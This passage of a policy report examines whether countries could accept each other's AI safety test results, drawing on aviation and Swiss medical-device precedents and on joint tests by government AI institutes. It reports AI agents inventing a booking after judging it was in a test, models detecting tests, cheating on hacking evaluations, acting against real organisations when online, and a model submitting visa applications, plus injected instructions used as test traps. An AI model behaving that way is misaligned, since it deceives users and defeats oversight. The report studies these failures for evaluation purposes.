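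The EU–US agreement remained in place, but EASA relied less on the FAA. Its head at the time, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that EASA had been steadily reducing its involvement in American projects but had now stopped reducing it, according to Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. Two American congressmen objected that EASA was abandoning the established practice of relying on the FAA, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). Manufacturers and trade groups told the GAO that foreign authorities were asking for more data and that approval times had become unpredictable, partly because those authorities trusted the FAA less. The industry had a commercial interest in quick approvals, but its account fits what EASA had announced.

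Relations later improved, and Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that the two agencies were again working as "trustful partners". A host that can do more or less checking without cancelling an agreement avoids the all-or-nothing choice that the EU faced over British clearing houses. But it can increase its checks only if it has kept enough engineers and test pilots to do them.

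### Swiss medical devices

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify medium- and high-risk medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. This system's weakness became widely known when the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. Partly in response, the EU passed a stricter medical device law in 2017 that requires notified bodies to make unannounced inspections.

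That law also set a deadline for Switzerland. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's device certificates because their rules were equivalent, but their agreement referred to the old EU law. Switzerland had prepared matching rules, but the agreement still had to be updated before the new law took full effect on 26 May 2021. The Commission refused a full update without progress on the wider treaty, over which the Swiss stock exchanges had already lost their equivalence. On 26 May Switzerland abandoned the treaty talks, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021), and recognition lapsed the same day.

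The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) set out the immediate consequences. Certificates from Swiss bodies were no longer valid in the EU, although the devices had not changed. Swiss manufacturers needed a representative in the EU, and an EU body had to certify their new medium- and high-risk devices. In March the EU had proposed letting existing certificates run until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides had not agreed in time.

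Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates because it needed the devices, rather than retaliating as it had over share trading. It did require European manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative after a transition period. Swissinfo noted that the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, had to ensure there were enough devices. In 2022 the Swiss parliament also told the government to open the market to devices approved elsewhere, such as in the United States, which would make the country less dependent on EU certificates.

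The lapse weakened safety monitoring as well as trade. Without an updated agreement, the EU continued to deny Swissmedic official access to its central device database, according to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*. GMP Publishing's *Switzerland EU MDR und a missing MRA* adds that the EU also excluded the regulator from the working groups that jointly monitor new devices. If a pacemaker failed in Austria, Swiss officials could not rely on hearing about it through the shared system. Country B should therefore keep exchanging warnings about dangerous AI models with country A even if it stops accepting A's tests.

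Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the EU's member governments announced a decision on signing a broad package of agreements with Switzerland, which could restore recognition.

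## What makes AI evaluation results comparable between countries

Two institutes can test the same AI model carefully and honestly and still get results that lead to opposite decisions. The problem is more basic than when the EU stopped accepting Swiss certificates for medical devices, because the tests behind those certificates were as sound as before.

### Fifty tasks and two verdicts

Suppose the institutes of countries A and B both give a new model the same 50 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a server with a known flaw. Both governments restrict any model that succeeds at more than 10% of them. A's institute sees 2 successes, or 4%, and A's government clears the model. B's institute sees 8, or 16%, and B's government restricts it. (These figures are invented.)

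Fifty tasks are a small sample of what a hacker might try, so both scores have a wide margin of error. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, is about 1% to 13% for A's score and about 8% to 29% for B's. Both intervals include the 10% threshold, so neither institute has established whether the model is above or below it. If the institutes had drawn separate sets of 50 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 9% of the time.

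Because A and B used the same tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task. If the model succeeded in B at the two tasks it had managed in A and at six others, all six disagreements favour B. With equivalent set-ups, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), so B's testers probably drew out more of the model's ability. If B's eight successes did not include A's two, the ten disagreements would split eight to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. B can tell these cases apart only if A shares the result of every task as well as the total.

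A and B also have to agree on how to apply the threshold. If a model could be cleared only when its whole interval was below 10%, A's government could not have cleared this one. With 50 tasks, a model would have to fail every task to be cleared, since a single success puts the upper end of the interval at about 10.5%. A's institute would need about 100 tasks to clear a model that succeeds 4% of the time.

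### Whether both tested the same model

Institutes that test a model before its release often get an unfinished version. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the British and American institutes among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5, and notes that OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, another country that accepts the result is relying on a test of a slightly different model from the one its people will use.

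Two institutes can also test the same version of a model and see different behaviour. NAAIMES warns that a model's capabilities may differ materially between the companies hosting it, for example because one of them compresses the model to save computing power. It advises evaluators to record the host as well as the version.

Safeguards make a bigger difference, because a refusal counts as a failure. If A's institute left them on and B's turned them off, results of 4% and 16% could both be correct. The American centre, CAISI (2026), compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards it had disabled, although the public versions have them. The comparison is fair for capability, but it does not show how much help the public can get from the American models.

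### The network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has held three joint exercises to find out how such differences arise. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network wanted to compare methods rather than learn anything new about the model, and it treated the exercise as a limited first step towards common testing practices.

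The second exercise examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

The same nine members published the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Agents are models that carry out a job in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate sets of tests.

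Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file or a password among the tweets the agent had to post. People graded the agents' actions. Depending on the language, the larger model acted safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%.

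The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across types of task. Country B therefore can't take Country A's English result and subtract a fixed amount for its own language. Some of the variation came from the translations. If translators changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, the tool could fail and lower the agent's score even if the agent had made no mistake.

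Grading caused even more trouble. Two other AI models graded the same work, and one disagreed with the human graders on pass or fail in 15% to 36% of cases, the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the human graders on work in Mandarin Chinese. In a typical dispute, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In the invented case, a grader that is wrong about 15% of 50 tasks would misjudge seven or eight of them, which is more than the gap between A and B.

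The results were more reassuring in the other set of tests, which covered hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Making the models' answers more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered by far the most. This suggests that A and B don't need to copy every detail of each other's set-ups, as long as they use the same tasks.

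### Singapore and South Korea

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, less reassuring experiment. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same 12 office jobs, such as processing a refund or writing a public help page from internal notes. They shared the criteria and used the same AI model as grader, but each built its own test environment. Each agent did every job ten times in each country.

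On the six jobs Singapore designed, the best agent completed 35 of 60 runs without a mistake in Singapore's environment (58.3%), but only 21 of 60 in South Korea's (35.0%). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and almost all of it concerned whether the agent did the job correctly. The institutes agreed on safety, finding that this agent had handled private data properly in 60 and 59 of the 60 runs. On the six South Korean jobs, one of the other agents met the fewest criteria for correct work in Singapore and the most in South Korea, so governments relying on different institutes' rankings would have chosen different agents.

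The environments differed in several ways. Singapore's agents talked directly to a simulated customer, whereas South Korea's had to call one as a tool. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last, and Singapore excluded 17 unfinished runs from its figures. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the environments to observe the same problem under different conditions, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

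A clumsy agent can look safe because an agent that never sends an email, for example, can't leak anything in it. For the agent that did worst on the South Korean jobs, the grader had to leave out 67 of 350 safety checks in South Korea for this reason, but only 8 of 318 in Singapore. If country A reports that an agent passed 95% of its safety checks, country B should ask how many checks A could not apply.

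### How much effort is enough

The hacking tests of July 2025 also seemed to settle how long testers should let a model work. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Seah and colleagues found that both models gained little beyond 1 million tokens per task, so the usual limit of 2.5 million seemed more than enough.

Within a year this was no longer true of the best models. In March 2026 UK AISI reported evidence that standard limits might be hiding what models could do. Its fuller study in July, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the longest hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that models could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than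 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

An agreement that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 would therefore have led tests to miss more of what each new model could do, even if both countries followed it exactly. UK AISI recommends reporting how the score changes as the limit rises. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and country B should treat it as one.

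Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets at each task. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the usual pass rate is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of tries. If a model has a 4% chance of success on each try at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. If A's institute allowed one try and B's allowed four, this would explain nearly all of the difference between their scores. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra tries usually help somewhat less than this, but they can still help a lot. In the 2025 exercise, about half the tasks in one benchmark were ones that a model solved on some tries but not others.

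The right number of tries depends on the danger. A criminal who can retry freely needs only one success. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI assistant is reliable should look at the average result across tries.

### One Chinese model, two estimates

In 2026 the American and British institutes separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed about as well on short hacking tasks as a leading model released five months earlier.

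The institutes measured different things. The American estimate combined nine benchmarks from five areas, according to Hong, a reporter for the Korean news site Digital Today. The British estimate covered only hacking. In the longer simulated network attack, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders in hacking. The institute also acknowledged that it had made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

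A host country could easily misuse these findings, even though they don't contradict each other. Suppose B waives its own test for any model at least six months behind the leaders. DeepSeek V4 Pro would qualify on the American figure but not on the British one for short tasks. A recognition agreement with such a rule would have to name the measurement it uses, because different measurements can put the same model a different number of months behind.

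The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its developer, Moonshot AI, had released the weights. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI published a single set of findings for both institutes. The institutes had already tested two American models jointly in late 2024, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Joint testing saves work, but it cannot show whether the two institutes would have reached the same result separately, which a country relying on only one of them needs to know.

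### What the network has agreed

In February 2026 the network published the principles its members agreed after their meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* contains the full text, which NIST published in the United States. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods well enough that others could, in principle, repeat it. They should match the amount of elicitation to the test's purpose, check the quality of their results and describe each evaluation separately. They should also report how uncertain their results are, write reports that non-specialists can understand, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

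The members had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, how much they should publish, or how flexible a common report template should be. They also did not know how best to test a whole AI system, meaning the model together with its tools and filters. This last gap is serious for recognition because people in country B will use the system rather than the bare model.

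These principles would make A's report easier for B to understand, but two institutes could follow all of them and still get 4% and 16%. The guide NAAIMES published in July is more specific. It recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders when they compare models, but not always the same instructions and settings. Using identical instructions can be unfair because they may suit one model and confuse another, so testers should adapt them to each model if the aim is to find out the most it can do.

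Adapting a test to a model uses up tasks, because a score on tasks that testers have practised with will be too high. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for practice and keeping the rest for the final score. That would leave 10 to 15 of the 50 tasks in the invented case. Even if the model failed all 15, the 95% interval for its success rate would reach about 20%, so nobody could say that the rate was below the 10% threshold. A and B would need several hundred tasks to elicit the model's abilities well and still get a precise result.

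The guide also covers only a small part of what institutes do. It deals with automated tests that use existing sets of questions, mostly to measure capabilities, and leaves out agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave. Country A's original report gave results for attacks on practice networks, deleted checks and disguised requests for help with weapons, none of which the guide covers. NAAIMES notes that many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and after a meeting in Seoul in July, UK AISI announced that the network would work on further guidance, with a focus on agents.

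### Models that detect the test

More than 100 experts prepared the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reviews the state of the science. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, they concluded that current evaluation methods often fail to predict AI's real-world performance, for example because the test environment is too different from the conditions of real use.

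Results are hard to compare partly because models can behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test. In the Singaporean and South Korean institutes' joint experiment, an agent that could not open a booking website concluded that it was in a test environment, invented a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar. Baek and colleagues found that agents rarely remarked on being tested, and did so in only one of the 12 jobs. But NAAIMES cautions that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this.

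Evaluators can make their tests harder for models to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is encouraging, but the result applies only to those models, and a later one may be better at telling the difference.

If a model can detect that it is being tested, country B can rely on some of country A's results more than others. If A's institute sees a model break into a network, the model can do it, whether or not it detected the test. If the institute sees the model behave well in 49 of 50 cases, B has to consider whether it would also behave well outside a test. B should therefore ask A for evidence that the model could not tell the test from real use. Repeating A's test with the same materials would not help much, because they would contain the same clues.

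Models can also get high scores by cheating, for instance by finding an answer file that the testers left behind. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A success is good evidence of a dangerous capability only if somebody has read the record of how the model achieved it.

### How long a result stays valid

A test result loses value when the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools. With a web browser or a program for scanning networks, the same model may succeed at tasks it failed a month earlier.

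A result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI points out that as tokens become cheaper, more people can afford the number needed for a capability to appear. At mid-2026 prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on one leading American model and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tester in country A might reasonably have ignored an attack that cost thousands of dollars to attempt, but country B should not rely on that judgement once the price has fallen to a few dollars.

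Institutes also change their tests. The British institute had given agents internet access in some hacking tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had used this access to act against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October with tighter controls, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agent with less internet access may score lower, so anyone comparing British results from before and after the change would have to allow for this.

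### What a recognition agreement would have to specify

| Condition | What A's institute would report | What A and B would settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and who hosted it | Which later changes require a new test |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off, and any attempts to get round them | Off for capability tests, on for tests of the safeguards themselves |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, including the internet | A minimum set |
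| Effort | The score at several token limits, and the instructions tried | A minimum limit, with a date for raising it |
| Attempts | The result of every attempt at every task | How many attempts, and whether one success is enough |
| Language | The languages used and who checked the translations | Which of B's languages A must include |
| Grading | Who or what graded, and how often human checkers disagreed | A common guide with rulings on borderline cases |
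| Test detection | Signs that the model had detected the test | How A should show that the test resembles real use |
| Threshold | The number of successes and the 95% interval | Whether the score or the whole interval must be below the threshold |
| Expiry | The date of the test | A last date for relying on it, and events that end its validity sooner |

A and B could keep different thresholds and still accept each other's measurements. But they would need a rule for when both have tested the same model and their results conflict. In a capability test, a genuine success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model may fail for lack of time, tools or good instructions. This is a reason to give B's result of 8 successes more weight than A's result of 2.

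Always accepting the highest score would be too strict, though, because the more institutes run a test, the more likely one of them is to get a high score by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 4%. An institute testing it on 50 tasks would get a score above the 10% threshold only about 1.4% of the time. If all ten members of the network ran the test independently, at least one would get such a score about 13% of the time. When two institutes disagree, it would be better to delay the release for a week or two on the basis of the higher score while they repeat the disputed tasks together, with the same tools, token limit and graders.

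## What governments have agreed on AI testing, and who controls access to the models

Two institutes can repeat disputed tests together only if both have access to the model. In September 2026 the British institute found that it could not count on access, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. No law or treaty gave Britain a right to the models.

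By December 2026, governments had promised a good deal of information sharing and some coordination of tests, but almost no mutual recognition of results. Under some agreements, governments only share information, as when country A's institute sends country B its report on the model that broke into 9 of 20 practice networks. Under others, they coordinate tests, so that both institutes use the same 20 networks or run the tests together.

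### Foreign testers under the EU's AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body outside the EU to do the work of a notified body, an organisation that certifies products under EU law, if its home country has an agreement with the EU. The testing body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. These requirements include being independent of the developers it assesses, employing enough skilled people and carrying liability insurance.

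Under a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, a laboratory in Seoul could certify an AI system for sale in France. It would assess the system against EU rules, much as laboratories under the British-American agreement on product testing assess goods against the importing country's rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act encourages the European Commission to seek such agreements, but no published agreement yet covers certificates under the Act.

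Article 39 contains no procedure for ending recognition. Inside the EU, the national authority that approved a notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval, and the Commission can step in if that authority fails to act. The EU and South Korea would have to decide in their agreement who holds these powers over the laboratory in Seoul. They would also have to update the agreement as EU law changes, or certificates could lapse, as they did for Swiss medical devices.

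Article 39 does not cover the tests that safety institutes run. Notified bodies examine only some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones and AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, and the EU has postponed the duties for all high-risk systems. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate chapter of the Act that gives notified bodies no role.

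Under that chapter, developers must evaluate any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. The code also requires testing by qualified outside evaluators, except if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days.

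Outside evaluators need expertise and good information security, but the code does not require them to be based in the EU, so an evaluation by the British institute or an American firm could count. The EU already relies on foreign testers to this extent, without a treaty and without having assessed their home countries. But the developer chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as a laboratory that a vendor hires for a security certificate.

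The EU is protected because it doesn't have to accept the evaluator's findings. Developers that follow the code send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The Act lets the Office test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or there are signs of a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore reads a foreign evaluation as evidence, and the EU has not promised to accept one in place of its own tests.

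### California and federal incident reports

California has gone further towards real recognition, although with the US federal government and for incident reports rather than tests. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

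The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. Financial regulators call this kind of arrangement substituted compliance. A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks California's law, so the state can seek a penalty even if the federal government does nothing.

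SB 53's rule on withdrawal is stricter than those in most financial arrangements. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions. The European Commission may choose whether to withdraw an equivalence decision, which let it use equivalence for bargaining. A duty to revoke leaves less room for this, though California officials still have to notice that the federal standard no longer qualifies and be willing to reach that conclusion.

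Under SB 53, a federal standard can qualify to apply in place of California's rules even if it does not require developers to send their reports to California. The state could therefore excuse developers from its rules and then learn of an incident only if a federal official told it. By contrast, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission made sure that it would keep receiving monthly figures from the European dealers it excused from American rules.

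### The American review of new models

President Trump set up the American review on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government gets up to 30 days of access, ahead of "other trusted partners".

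The order leaves early access voluntary and says it is not intended to create a licence or permit for AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, warns that developers may learn little about how the government assessed their models, because officials will share results only "as appropriate". The order also sets no deadlines for the government's replies and doesn't define the standard for designating a model, so developers would struggle to challenge a designation.

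Country B would have little to recognise, because the order creates no licence and a developer that completes the review has no American approval to show. If a model goes on sale after 30 days with American officials, B cannot tell whether the officials found no problems, found a problem that the developer corrected, or found a problem but had no power to stop the release. B may not even know whether the developer took part in the review.

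On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by six companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

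Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, was to demand that companies report and immediately fix rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

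The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that it commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules. California might one day be able to designate the task force's reporting system as equivalent, but the federal government would first have to write down what companies must report and when.

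### The September call and the Paris Declaration

On 22 September the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for tighter control of the most advanced models. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore. According to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want companies to be required to test every model before launch and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess its risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify whether companies and states comply.

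A mandatory test for every model would set the kind of minimum standard that mutual recognition needs, though the call does not specify what the test would have to contain. The call also asks governments to make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region, which matters to countries with no institute. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Developers in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, so most signatories were asking for tests that they could not order any developer at home to undergo.

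France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. It does not list Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Of the ten members of the international network of testing institutes, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

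The declaration commits governments, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework is to focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the loss of control over AI. The signatories see a role for the institutes' network in making results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

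Of these promises, the standard format would probably help a host country most. If country A had to publish the token limit, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards with every score, country B could judge the result without having to ask A for those details. But the promise covers only non-sensitive findings, and governments regard much of what they learn about hacking and weapons as sensitive. The declaration also sets no deadline for the framework, the format or the repository.

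The passage closest to recognition commits the signatories to ensure compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" lets a country without the staff to write its own standard adopt a British or an international one. But the passage covers only standards, so a country could adopt another's standard and still repeat every test. Each national authority also chooses which standards to recognise. The standards must be "rigorous", but the text doesn't define the word, so if France recognised a demanding standard and another signatory a weak one, both could say they had kept their promise.

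The developers' commitments are looser than the governments'. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let a particular government test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice. Governments also recognise the need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. This relates to the question that Icesave left to the courts, which the governments have so far only acknowledged.

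### Britain's partnerships

Smaller agreements can be more precise because fewer governments have to accept the wording. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together. Britain and Canada announced a partnership between their institutes in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026.

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges about what the best models can do and how to test them. The two governments can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This channel, which most countries lack, partly makes up for the limits of public reporting, because British officials can show Canadian officials a finding about weapons that neither would publish.

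The two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They also plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. This is the clearest use of the word "recognition" in any of the agreements between governments, but it refers to companies' practices for keeping AI secure. Neither government has committed to accepting the other's conclusions about a model.

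Britain plans to do more in 2027, when it will chair the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of its principles is that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

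The offer could be valuable to a country with three officials working on AI, which might learn more from a British test than from any it could run itself. The institute is also frank about how much testing can achieve. In a letter to Burnham quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. But what the institute can find out about most of the leading models depends on American companies and the American government, so a country that relied on the institute would depend on them too.

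### China

China requires developers to test before release, unlike most governments that call for mandatory tests. Since 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register the service. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and people must judge at least 90% of a sample of the answers to be acceptable.

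The Chinese test mainly checks a model's output for incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of copyright and other harmful or unreliable answers. A model could pass easily and still be able to break into a hospital's network, or it could fail for political reasons that country B doesn't share. Country B would therefore have little use for the result, even if it completely trusted the testers.

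China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system for testing and evaluating AI risks and for sharing information about threats. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. These aims overlap a good deal with those of the Paris Declaration, which China did not sign.

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step covered tests of commercial models, and no published agreement commits either country to accept or even exchange such tests.

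| Law or agreement | Force | Shares information | Coordinates tests | Recognises anything foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 39 | Law, but needs an agreement with the other country | No | No | Foreign certifiers of some high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Developers report to the AI Office | No | Foreign evaluators may count, but the AI Office can retest |
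| California's SB 53 | State law | Incident reports to the state | No | Federal reporting standards, if the state designates them |
| American review of June 2026 | Voluntary | Results go to developers "as appropriate" | No | No |
| Network of institutes | Voluntary | Methods and some results | Three joint exercises | No |
| Call of 22 September | Political statement | Asks for shared incident reports | Asks for common standards | No |
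| Paris Declaration | Political statement | Promises a standard format and a repository | Promises a common framework | Lets each authority recognise standards |
| UK–Canada partnership | Political statement | Yes, including secret reports | Under exploration | Aims at recognising security practices |

### How Britain lost access and got it back

Developers have let the British institute test models before their release since 2023. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, before launching it for a limited group of approved organisations on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and that there are fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

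In June, the American government had already temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to admit more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

On 24 September, Politico revealed a broader policy. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). Two days before the report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the Claude launch was the second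 time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A senior American official gave two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in government software, it makes sense to repair them before more people can use the model, and each extra group with access is another possible source of leaks. The argument is weaker because British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and British officials have to wait while their American counterparts use the model to find and repair flaws. An ally's testers are also among the people least likely to misuse it.

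The second reason was that "they're American companies". The official added that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier practice, unless American officials had previously finished their tests early enough for the British to test the models before release. The June order would fit that sequence if foreign institutes count as "other trusted partners", since it gives the government up to 30 days of access before those partners.

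On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course and would again let developers give the British institute early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters.

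Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing and that this led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, while earlier reports describe a request and say only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The companies may also have had their own reasons to stop. But a company that depends on the American government for contracts, and has recently had its exports blocked, may see little difference between a request and an order.

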